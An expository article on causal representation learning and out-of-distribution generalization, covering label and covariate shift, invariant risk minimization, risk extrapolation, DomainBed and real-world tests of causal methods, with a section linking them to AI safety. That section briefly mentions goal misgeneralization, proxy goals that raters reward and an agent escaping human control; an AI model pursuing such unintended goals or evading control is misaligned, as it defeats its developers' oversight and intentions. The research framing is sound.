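# Causal representation learning, out-of-distribution generalization and AI safety

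## Distribution shift, causal models and the safety problems they bear on

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden causes behind raw data, such as the objects behind the pixels of a video. Research on out-of-distribution generalization studies when a trained system keeps working after its circumstances change. Many researchers work in both fields, which share the working idea that a system should cope better with change if it has learned what causes what, rather than only what tends to occur together. Some of these researchers have since applied the idea to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

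The training distribution, written P(X, Y), describes how often each input X occurs with each answer Y in the process that generates a machine learning system's training examples. The standard guarantees of learning theory hold only if later cases come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters later, and out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing as intended after such a shift.

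In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. They scored each network by the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on X-rays from both institutions scored 0.931 on new patients from those two and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

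Much of that 0.931 probably reflected differences between the hospitals rather than signs of pneumonia in the lungs. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Networks could also identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by building training sets that differed only in the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, scores rose at those two hospitals but not at Indiana. The parts of an image that reveal the hospital are spurious features, meaning that they predict the answer in training but stop doing so when circumstances change.

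### Three ways for a hospital to differ

To see how the kinds of shift differ, suppose that software checks X-rays for a shadow on the lung. It finds one in 80% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of those without. At its home hospital, 1% of patients have pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients there, it finds a shadow in 8 of the 10 with pneumonia and 99 of the 990 without, so a patient with a shadow has about a 7% chance of having pneumonia (8 out of 107).

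If the software is moved to a hospital where 34% of patients have pneumonia, and lungs and scanners are unchanged, then out of 1,000 patients, 272 sick ones and 66 others will show a shadow. A patient with a shadow now has an 80% chance of having pneumonia, so software that still reported 7% would be badly wrong. This is called label shift, in which P(Y) changes while P(X | Y), the way the disease appears, stays the same.

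In covariate shift, the opposite case, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model forecasts lung cancer from smoking habits, and then a smoking ban changes the population's habits but not the risk for a person with any given habits. A hospital model that predicted pneumonia from age would also face covariate shift if the new hospital's patients were older but had the same risk at each age. The shift is harmless in principle, but in practice a simple curve that fits well where training patients were plentiful may fit badly among the very old, and nothing guarantees good predictions for kinds of patient who were missing from training.

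The process that links X and Y can also change. A new scanner may render the same lungs differently, or the new hospital's radiologists may apply a different standard for recording pneumonia. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the first acquisition shift and the second annotation shift. They see no clear remedy for annotation shift unless someone can say how the standard changed, and warn that staff may have to relabel some of the data by hand.

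The right correction depends on the kind of shift, which is not always visible. If only the disease rate has changed, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the new rate without diagnosing any new patients. Call the new rate q. The share of X-rays with a shadow must be 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), where 0.8 and 0.1 are the shares among patients with and without pneumonia. If the software finds shadows in 33.8% of patients, then q is 0.34. (With many diseases, the same step becomes a system of linear equations.) But if pneumonia is still at 1% and a faulty scanner puts a shadow on a third of healthy lungs, the software also finds shadows in 33.8% of patients, and the calculation wrongly gives a pneumonia rate of 34%. This is why *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*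 (2024) treats detecting a shift as insufficient for safe use and tries to identify its type as well.

### Seeing and intervening

Telling an epidemic from a faulty scanner requires knowing how the data came about, and a causal model records that knowledge. It consists of a graph, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects, and a mechanism for each variable, a rule that produces its value from its causes and random noise. An intervention sets a variable, or changes its mechanism, from outside. Setting X to x is written do(X = x). To work out the result, we delete the arrows into X, fix X at x and leave every other mechanism unchanged.

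The probability of Y among cases where X happens to occur, P(Y | X), can differ from its probability when someone makes X occur, P(Y | do(X)). For example, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) remark in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*.

The second hospital shows how much the two can differ. Let Y be pneumonia as confirmed by a laboratory test. The disease causes the shadow, so the graph is Y → X. If Y is instead the verdict a radiologist writes after looking at the image, the graph is X → Y. Suppose the numbers are identical in both cases: 27.2% of patients have a shadow and a positive Y, 6.6% a shadow only, 6.8% a positive Y only, and 59.4% neither. Now suppose someone paints a shadow onto every X-ray before anyone reads it.

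| Graph | Positive Y among patients seen to have a shadow | Positive Y after someone paints a shadow on every X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Y → X (Y is the laboratory result) | 80% | 34% |
| X → Y (Y is the radiologist's verdict) | 80% | 80% |

Painting the X-rays gives nobody pneumonia, so the laboratory rate stays at 34%. The radiologist judges from the image, so the radiologist's rate rises to 80%. The two causal graphs give different results under this edit but exactly the same observed data, so a million more unedited X-rays would not distinguish them. Castro and colleagues recommend this thought experiment to people who build medical models. If editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label, the image is a cause of the label.

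Observing only two variables is not enough to tell which causes the other. That takes something more, such as an experiment, data from several settings, or an added assumption. One such assumption, which appears in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), is that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. If this holds, the data will generally fit that form in only one direction, though there are exceptions, such as a linear relation with Gaussian noise. Identifiability, the problem of which data and assumptions are enough to determine hidden variables, is central to causal representation learning.

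### Why most mechanisms should survive a shift

Take weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, an example from Schölkopf and colleagues' 2021 review. Altitude A influences average temperature T. The joint distribution of the two can be split up in either of two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) · P(T | A) = P(T) · P(A | T)

Both splits are mathematically correct. But the countries have stations at different heights, so P(A) differs between them, while P(T | A) reflects the physics of the atmosphere and should be nearly the same. The split that follows the causal arrow therefore has one part that changes and one that carries over, whereas both parts of the split that runs against the arrow will usually change. Researchers call each setting, here a country, an environment, and they call a relation invariant if it stays the same across environments.

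The example rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which the process that generates the data consists of separate modules. Changing one module does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. From this principle, Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, according to which a small change in a distribution usually comes from changes in only a few mechanisms. In the hospital example, an outbreak changes how many people fall ill but not how the illness looks on film.

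The word "usually" is needed because this is an unproven hypothesis about the world. In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues defended the independence assumption as plausible for natural mechanisms, which operate the same way whatever their inputs. The assumption is more plausible for lungs than for institutions. A radiologist who hears of an outbreak, for example, may well start to read the same shadow differently, in which case two mechanisms, the spread of the disease and the reading of scans, have changed together.

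In the 1940s, the economist Trygve Haavelmo already assumed that one equation in a model could change while the others stayed the same. Herbert Simon made invariance under intervention a test of causal order, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later built a general theory of causal graphs. Statistical work took a different approach to distribution shift. James Heckman proposed a correction for unrepresentative samples in 1974, and in 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed handling covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test cases. A workshop at NIPS 2006, a leading machine learning conference, led to a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, in which Storkey matched each common type of shift to a causal graph. He also concluded that a model of P(Y | X) can do well while the distribution stays the same and fail as soon as it shifts, because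 the true causal arrow runs from Y to X.

Bernhard Schölkopf's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen turned these observations into a research programme. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), he recalls that the group began with the intuition that causal mechanisms should be invariant, and then noticed how often classifiers infer causes from their effects. In handwriting recognition, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the classifier has to infer the intention from the image.

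Their 2012 paper also drew a testable prediction from the principle. Semi-supervised learning adds inputs without answers, such as X-rays that nobody has diagnosed, to the labelled examples in the hope of improving predictions. If X causes Y and the mechanism is independent of its input, extra examples of X contain no information about P(Y | X) and should not help, but they may help if Y causes X. To test this, Schölkopf and colleagues reused results from three published studies, sorting the datasets by causal direction. In the study of regression problems, the extra inputs reduced error on all seven datasets where the target was a cause of the inputs (p = 0.016), and made little difference on the nine where it was an effect (p = 0.65). These results are encouraging but limited, because they sorted the datasets by their own judgement and a null result on nine datasets is weak evidence that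 no effect exists.

This appealed to people who study generalization because, if only a few mechanisms change, a system that has learned them separately can keep most of what it knows and relearn the rest. If the world may change in any way, the system's performance after the change can be arbitrarily bad, and there is no point in learning. But the theory did not explain how to find the variables. Weather stations supply altitude and temperature, but individual pixels cause very little, and the 2021 review named the discovery of high-level causal variables in raw data as a central problem for AI. Other researchers tried to get the same benefit without learning a causal graph. Invariant risk minimization, a training method from 2019, searches directly for relations that hold across environments.

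### From predictors to agents

A diagnostic model only answers questions, but much of AI safety concerns systems that act. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses "agent" to mean a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome and would choose differently if it knew their consequences had changed. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each possible observation. Reward is the numerical score that training teaches the system to increase. Regret is how much less a policy achieves than the best possible policy in the same situation, so an agent that scores 7 points where 10 were possible has a regret of 3. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

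Safety researchers care about distribution shift because developers test a system in some situations and then rely on it in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between results in pre-release tests and behaviour in the real world, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. An agent's failure can be worse than a wrong answer, because the agent may remain fully competent in the new situation and use that competence for something its designers never wanted. This is called goal misgeneralization. Nobody can safely stage tests of some of the situations that matter most, such as one in which an agent could escape human control.

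Proponents hope that causal ideas can help predict or prevent such failures. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2021 review, has gone further and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals of its own. The remaining questions are what these ideas have contributed to safety research and whether their proponents have stayed in it.

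## Learning relations that stay the same across environments

If most mechanisms stay the same when circumstances change, researchers can compare data from several environments and keep only the relations that hold in all of them. Since 2015 they have built several methods on this idea. The methods work on small artificial problems, and researchers have proved that they work more generally under strict conditions. On standard image benchmarks, however, the methods have mostly done no better than ordinary training.

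Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the aim with three variables. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

X1 = noise of variance s, Y = X1 + noise of variance s, X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2, and s differs between environments. The best prediction from X1 alone is X1 itself, whatever the value of s. The best prediction from both is X1 plus a fraction s/(s + 1) of X2 − X1, because this difference is the sum of Y's noise and X2's own noise, and Y's noise contributes that fraction of the variance of this difference. X1 therefore gets a weight of 1/(s + 1) and X2 a weight of s/(s + 1), so the weight on X2 is 0.91 when s is 10 and 0.95 when s is 20.

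During training, the two-feature rule is more accurate. With s = 1, it predicts the average of X1 and X2 and has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the rule that uses only the cause. But if the sign of X2 flips in a new environment, so that X2 = −Y + noise, the error of the two-feature rule rises to 3.5, while that of the causal rule stays at 1. Choosing the causal rule means giving up some accuracy in familiar conditions to protect against larger errors in unfamiliar ones.

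Invariance has a stronger and a weaker definition. Under the stronger one, a set of features S has an invariant relation to Y if the whole distribution P(Y | S) is the same in every environment. The weaker one requires only the average of Y given S to be the same. X1 meets the weaker definition here but not the stronger one, because s changes how widely Y scatters around X1.

### Testing every set of features

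*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduces invariant causal prediction, a statistical method based on the stronger definition. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, then P(Y | S) stays the same however much the other variables change, provided that nobody has interfered with Y's own mechanism. The method tests every possible set of features for invariance and reports only the features that appear in all the sets that pass.

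We can see why it takes only the shared features by changing the example so that Y's noise always has variance 1. The variance of X1 is 1 in environment A and 4 in environment B.

| Features used | Best weights in A | Best weights in B | Squared error in A | Squared error in B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | No |
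| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets pass, and one of them contains X2, which is not a cause of Y. That set passes because the link from Y to X2 is the same in both environments. Only X1 is in both sets, so the method returns X1.

This caution limits how often the method reports features that do not cause Y. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every reported feature belongs to it. The user must know that Y's mechanism stayed the same across environments, but does not need to know what else changed.

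However, the method often identifies no causes. With a single environment, every relation is trivially the same everywhere, so every set of features passes, even the empty one, and no feature appears in all of them. More environments can add to the causes that the data identify but never remove any. The number of sets to test also doubles with each new variable, so the method cannot be used on images. In the original example, where s varies, the method would reject all four sets, including the right one, because the noise in Y differs between environments.

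### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could train a neural network on raw inputs and tolerate changes in noise. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses the weaker definition. Let Φ be a function that turns the input into features, w a predictor that turns the features into an answer, and Rₑ the average error in environment e. IRM solves this problem:

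Invariant risk minimization learns a data representation Φ and a predictor w that minimize the sum of the risks Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments e, on the condition that w is the best predictor on top of Φ in each environment separately.

If a background colour goes with cows in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the best weight to put on it differs between the two countries. This violates the condition, so the network has to leave the colour out of Φ.

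Solving this exactly is very hard, since checking the condition means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

Minimize the sum over environments of Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1]²

Here Φ produces the prediction and w is a number that multiplies it. If the slope is not zero, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the predictor is not the best one there. λ sets how heavily a nonzero slope is penalized.

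For instance, averaging X1 and X2 is the best rule when s = 1, but when s = 4 the error would fall if we multiplied every prediction by 1.14. The rule therefore incurs a penalty in the second environment. For any rule aX1 + bX2, the slope is zero exactly when

s · [(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

Infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation for one value of s. If it must hold for two different values, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The solution a = 1 has the lower error, so a heavy enough penalty recovers the causal rule from two environments without needing a causal graph.

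Arjovsky and colleagues proved a more general result for linear models when there are enough environments and they differ in enough ways. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks, so they tested a neural network on an artificial problem, the coloured digits.

### The coloured digits

The experiment starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9. The experimenters first flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of cases in the test environment.

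Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization) pools the data from all environments and minimizes the average error. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, and the network trained this way relied mainly on colour, as expected.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
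| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without using colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed almost as well as the network that never saw any colour. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the experimenters had chosen IRM's settings, such as the size of λ, partly by checking accuracy in the test environment. A developer preparing for an unknown environment has no test data to check. The result shows that the penalty can steer a network away from colour, but not that such a developer would find the settings needed.

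### Risk extrapolation

In the coloured digits example, a rule based on colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) treat a change in a rule's error between training environments as a warning that the error may change much more when the same kind of shift goes further.

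An older approach, robust optimization, minimizes the worst error over all mixtures of the training environments. The colour rule's error is 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other, so no mixture raises it above 20%, and the colour rule still looks better than the shape rule, whose error is 25%. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights on the environments, as long as all the weights add up to 1. Weights of 8 and −7 give the colour rule an error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the same as its error in the test environment. The shape rule's error stays at 25% under these weights.

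The authors found a simpler version more stable and effective:

Minimize the sum of the errors R₁, …, Rₘ + β · (variance of R₁, …, Rₘ)

A large β pushes the errors in all environments towards equality, even if this means more errors in the easiest one. With the settings from the IRM experiment, this version scored 68.7% in the coloured digits' test environment. It also beat IRM on variants that added differences in the mix of digits or colours between the training environments.

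But equal errors are the wrong target when some environments are harder than others. In the example with X1, Y and X2, the causal rule has an error of s, so if s varies between environments, the penalty counts against the correct rule. Krueger and colleagues confirmed that their method does badly on such problems, while IRM succeeds. If one hospital's scans are blurrier than another's, the penalty could worsen diagnoses at the hospital with clearer scans without improving them at the other.

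### Where the theory fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments IRM needs in a model where some features always relate to the label in the same way, while d others relate to it differently in each environment. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the best solution to IRM's problem uses those d features and has a lower training error than the right predictor.

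IRM accepts a combination of changeable features if its best weight happens to be the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one equation that the combination has to satisfy. If there are at least as many changeable features as equations, some combination will satisfy them all by coincidence, and it will probably fail in the next environment. The example with X1, Y and X2 is a favourable case because it has one changeable feature and two environments. Photographs may differ in hundreds of ways, including background, lighting and camera, but a developer may have data from only five places.

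The result is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that ignores the changeable features on inputs like those in training and uses them on all others. Almost no training inputs fall into the second group, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, the predictor behaves just like an ordinarily trained one, and it can be wrong almost every time if the changeable features' correlations with the label have reversed. They extended these results to risk extrapolation and other alternatives to IRM. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well under the method, but not that training would produce it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training environments that barely overlap.

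Their counterexample has no such gap, because it has only four possible inputs. Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. X2 agrees with Y 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The exact version of IRM uses only X1 and has an average loss of 0.18 in every environment. Ordinary training has a loss of about 0.15 in the training environments and 0.28 in the test environment. The practical version of IRM, with the strictest possible penalty, has a test loss of 0.38, so it relies on X2 more than ordinary training does.

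The failure comes from replacing the exact condition with the penalty. The penalty is zero whenever scaling all the predictions up or down would not improve them, but the predictor could still be improved in other ways. Adding training environments does not help if X2 disagrees with Y less than 28% of the time in each, because the practical version of IRM still picks the same bad predictor. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, the damage was milder, and IRM did about as well as ordinary training.

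Developers cannot simply return to requiring that correlations be exactly the same in every environment. In finite samples, chance alone makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so this requirement is likely to rule out every useful predictor.

### The DomainBed comparison

Domain generalization means training on several environments and then predicting in one that was absent from training. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of algorithms for it, often with different datasets and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also co-written the IRM paper, built a common test called DomainBed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes the first version, in which they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. They held out one environment at a time and tested on it.

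Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best of the nine 67.2%. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however the experimenters chose the settings. Krueger and colleagues later ran risk extrapolation on four of the datasets and also found that it did about as well as ordinary training. These scores are now of historical interest, but they changed what researchers had to show before claiming an improvement.

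On the coloured digits, one of the seven datasets, the result depended on how the experimenters chose settings. When they chose by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the three ways of hiding an environment. When they chose by accuracy in the hidden environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A network that uses colour also does well on held-out data from the training environments, so a developer who selects the most accurate network on such data will tend to undo the penalty's effect.

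Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left open the possibility that the other algorithms could help. They suspected ordinary training had done so well because they used larger networks, tuned them carefully, and randomly cropped and recoloured the training images, which makes some incidental features useless. They also doubted whether the datasets were a fair test, asking why anyone would expect a network trained on photographs to recognize cartoons.

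Another reason is that the relation between image and label changed across environments only for the coloured digits. In the other datasets the pictures changed, but the right label for a given picture probably did not. The original IRM paper anticipated this. When people label images by looking at them, the image causes the label, as with the radiologist's verdict in the hospital example, and ordinary training often works well enough. The paper expected invariance to help more in tasks such as predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the disease causes both.

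### Replies, and the position by 2025

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* that poor training practice caused part of the trouble. Earlier experiments on the coloured digits computed every training step from all 50,000 images at once, which can leave a network stuck with a mediocre solution. Using small batches raised the average accuracy of seven IRM variants from 67.0% to 68.4%. They also found that testing in a single environment can make a network look more invariant than it is, and recommended testing across many. The 1.4-point gain from small batches does not resolve the objection about the number of environments.

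*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and concludes that methods of this kind still did not reliably beat ordinary training. Ensembles, which combine several trained networks or average one network's weights from different points in training, did so by a large margin. Most of them involve no causal reasoning.

Their explanation is that the older methods are designed to meet conditions that would guarantee success, but which nobody can check with only a few environments. Trying to meet these conditions may discard information the network needs. For example, a penalty that removes everything that varies between hospitals might also remove some signs of disease. Ensembles are more likely to keep such information because different networks pick up different features. Vuong and colleagues also designed a method to preserve it, which did better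 in all their experiments. However, many earlier methods had also done well in their inventors' own tests, which is why DomainBed was created.

Large pretrained models make the older benchmarks harder to interpret. A model trained on much of the public web was probably trained on many cartoons and sketches, so a held-out environment of such images is no longer new to it. It may be very accurate there without any method for finding invariant relations. The problem illustrated by the coloured digits remains after pretraining. If developers fine-tune the model on data in which colour predicts the label better than shape, a network that uses colour will still have a lower training error than one that uses shape, however well the model could already recognize digits.

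### Bounding the error instead

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives a method for bounding a predictor's error in a new environment. The user supplies data from the old environments and a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms may differ in the new one. These inputs often don't determine the error exactly, so the method computes the highest error possible under any causal model that fits both the data and the diagram. A second procedure uses these bounds to search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error.

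One example shows that the causes of Y are not always the safest features. Ten binary causes determine Y, except that a hidden disturbance reverses it 20% of the time. A variable W matches the disturbance almost perfectly in the two old environments but no better than chance in the new one. In all three environments, a variable Z copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise.

| Features used | Error in first old environment | Error in second old environment | Error in new environment |
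|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Although Z is an effect of Y, it is by far the best predictor in the new environment because the mechanism that produces Z does not change. Using only causes of Y would lead to five times as many errors there.

For safety, a bound on the worst case is more useful than a good average score on a benchmark. But if the diagram omits a mechanism that changes, the true error can exceed the bound. An expert may be able to draw the diagram for a dozen medical variables and say which mechanisms could differ at another hospital, but nobody can yet do this for the inner features of a large language model.

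### What safety work would have to supply

All the training methods here need labelled data from several environments, a record of which environment each example came from, and a spurious feature whose relation to the label varies between environments. Splitting one large dataset at random does not produce such environments, because each part has the same distribution. Shuffling data from many sources together, a routine step in machine learning, erases the record of where each example came from.

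Safety researchers often lack the necessary variation between training environments. They worry about proxy goals, meaning unintended goals that call for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. If the two goals call for the same behaviour in every training environment, both have an invariant relation to the reward, and comparing environments cannot show which one the system has learned. The same problem would arise with the coloured digits if colour matched the label equally often in both training environments.

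Labels can be a problem too. Suppose that human raters score a model's answers and prefer those that sound confident. If they do so in every environment, the link between sounding confident and scoring well is stable, and a method that keeps stable relations will keep this one. Exposing it would require an environment in which the scores depend on whether the answers are true, which is difficult to provide for questions that the raters cannot check. Nobody can collect labelled examples from situations that are too dangerous to stage, either.

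Developers who suspect that a particular feature is spurious can vary it deliberately by training on situations that separate the two goals. This makes a special penalty less necessary, because ordinary training also stops rewarding a feature that no longer predicts the label. Methods for finding invariant relations would be most valuable against spurious features that nobody has thought of, but they work only if the available environments happen to vary those features.

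## Recovering hidden causal variables from raw data

Causal representation learning (CRL) aims to recover hidden causal variables, and the causal graph that connects them, from raw data. In a video of a billiard table, for example, the variables include the positions of the balls, which no single pixel records.

Causal discovery is an easier problem, because it starts with variables that have already been measured and looks only for the causal arrows between them. Magliacane's university lecture *Causal Representation Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a table of three variables, including GDP, and the sets of graphs that fit the table. Ordinary representation learning starts from raw data, but it looks for features that help with a task, such as compressing an image or predicting the next word. Those features can work very well even if each one mixes the positions of several balls with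 the lighting.

In the usual formulation of CRL, hidden variables z follow a causal model, and a fixed mixing function g turns them into the observed data, x = g(z). For the video, g represents the camera and everything between the balls and the lens. The learner has only x. The hidden variables are identifiable if any two models that meet the stated assumptions and produce the same distribution of x must also have the same z, up to harmless differences such as order or units.

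### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose each picture in a collection shows a ball at height Z1 under a lamp of brightness Z2. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

U1 = (Z1 + Z2)/√2, U2 = (Z1 − Z2)/√2

These are also Gaussian with variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent too. They also determine height and brightness exactly. A learner that outputs U1 ("high and bright") and U2 ("high and dim") therefore fits the pictures as well as one that outputs height and brightness. So does a learner that rotates the two variables by any other angle, and collecting more pictures would not help tell these learners apart.

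This happens because a cloud of points from two such Gaussians is round. Two independent uniform variables fill a square instead, and rotating the square 45 degrees makes its coordinates dependent, since an extreme value of one then limits the other. A learner could detect that dependence and reject the rotated description. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore allow at most one Gaussian source of noise in their study of linear mixing, *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*.

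If the mixing may be nonlinear, assuming the variables are non-Gaussian is no longer enough to recover them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that for any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many other sets of variables have the same distribution and can produce the same data, even though each new variable depends on all the old ones. One such set comes from stretching each variable until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. The theorem rules out recovering the variables from unlabelled data alone, but it doesn't rule out methods that add assumptions or other kinds of data.

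Causal arrows between the hidden variables create a further ambiguity. In the weather station example, a learner might replace temperature with how much warmer a station is than usual for its altitude. That difference is independent of altitude, so the learner would report two variables with no arrow between them. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) describes the general case, in which S2 = h(S1) + noise and a learner that looks for independent noise terms will accept S1 and the noise in place of S1 and S2.

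### What interventions add

Suppose someone raises the ball by 3 units and takes a second batch of pictures. Only the height has changed, and brightness is the same as before, but U1 and U2 have both changed by 2.1 units. If the learner is told that the second batch came from an intervention on a single variable, it can reject the rotated description.

It can even work out the height. Both batches went through the same camera, so the camera's effect cancels when we compare how probable a given picture is in each batch:

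log [p₂(x) / p₁(x)] = 3 · Z1 − 4.5

A classifier that learns to tell the two batches apart has to estimate this quantity. In doing so it learns the ball's height, although nobody labelled the pictures with heights.

Varıcı and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which Chen and colleagues summarize. It assumes that the mixing is linear and that each hidden variable has an environment in which an intervention cuts it off from its causes and draws its values from a new distribution. With unlimited data, the hidden variables are then identifiable up to order and scale, and the causal graph exactly. If the interventions only alter how a variable depends on its causes, each recovered variable may be a blend of the true one and its ancestors, and the graph shows only which variables are ancestors of which.

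The weather station example shows why it matters that an intervention cuts the arrows into its target. A warm spell that adds 5 degrees everywhere raises both the temperature and the surplus by 5 degrees and changes nothing else, so both descriptions still fit. If engineers put every thermometer in a heated box and set the box's temperature at random, temperature no longer depends on altitude, but the surplus now does, because it is still defined as the temperature minus the usual value for that altitude. The description without an arrow would then need to add one to explain an intervention that was supposed to remove arrows.

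Other kinds of data can supply the missing information. When two instruments record the same event, a learner can isolate what the recordings share. Comparing photographs taken before and after one change shows what changed. In a video, causes come before their effects, and knowing when someone intervened narrows the possibilities further. Researchers may also assume sparsity, meaning that each hidden variable has few direct links. This rules out many descriptions in which every variable depends on every other.

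Even in theory, recovering hidden causal variables requires data from many environments or interventions. The method of Chen and colleagues needs at least as many environments as hidden variables. With nonlinear mixing, Varıcı and colleagues needed two different interventions per variable, each cutting it off from its causes, plus data collected without interventions. *Beyond identifiability* (2026), which tries to reduce the number of environments in the linear case, notes that practical methods with guarantees for limited data have been hard to find.

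### The light tunnel

Most researchers have tested CRL methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a light tunnel, a real chamber containing a lamp, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarizing filters. Its five inputs are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters chose a causal model for these inputs, drew values from it, and gave each method only the resulting images and sensor readings and any extra information it normally uses. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to help explain any failures.

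| Method | Extra information | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL | An environment for an intervention on each input | Correlation with true inputs 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Multiview CRL | Several instruments that share some inputs | Recovers colours but not filter angles | About the same |
| CITRIS | A time series with a record of each intervention | Share of variance explained in matching inputs 0.09 | 0.12 |

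Contrastive CRL compares batches much as in the ball example. Its theory allows nonlinear mixing but assumes a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. The experimenters met that condition and supplied 60,000 images, 10,000 from each environment. The five variables form only ten pairs, yet on the real images the method's graphs differed from the true graph by an average of 7.6 arrows. The five training runs also gave very different graphs. On simulated images, the average difference was 2 arrows. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the images, which came from the camera and the lamp's flicker.

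The multiview method's failure is odder because one of the instruments measured a filter's angle almost perfectly, so the method only had to find the same quantity in the images. It did not, although a network of the same design easily found the angles when trained with labels. CITRIS failed even in the simulator, and Gamella and colleagues could not determine why. They had skipped the step its inventors use to choose among trained versions, because it requires the true values of the hidden variables, which a real user would not have.

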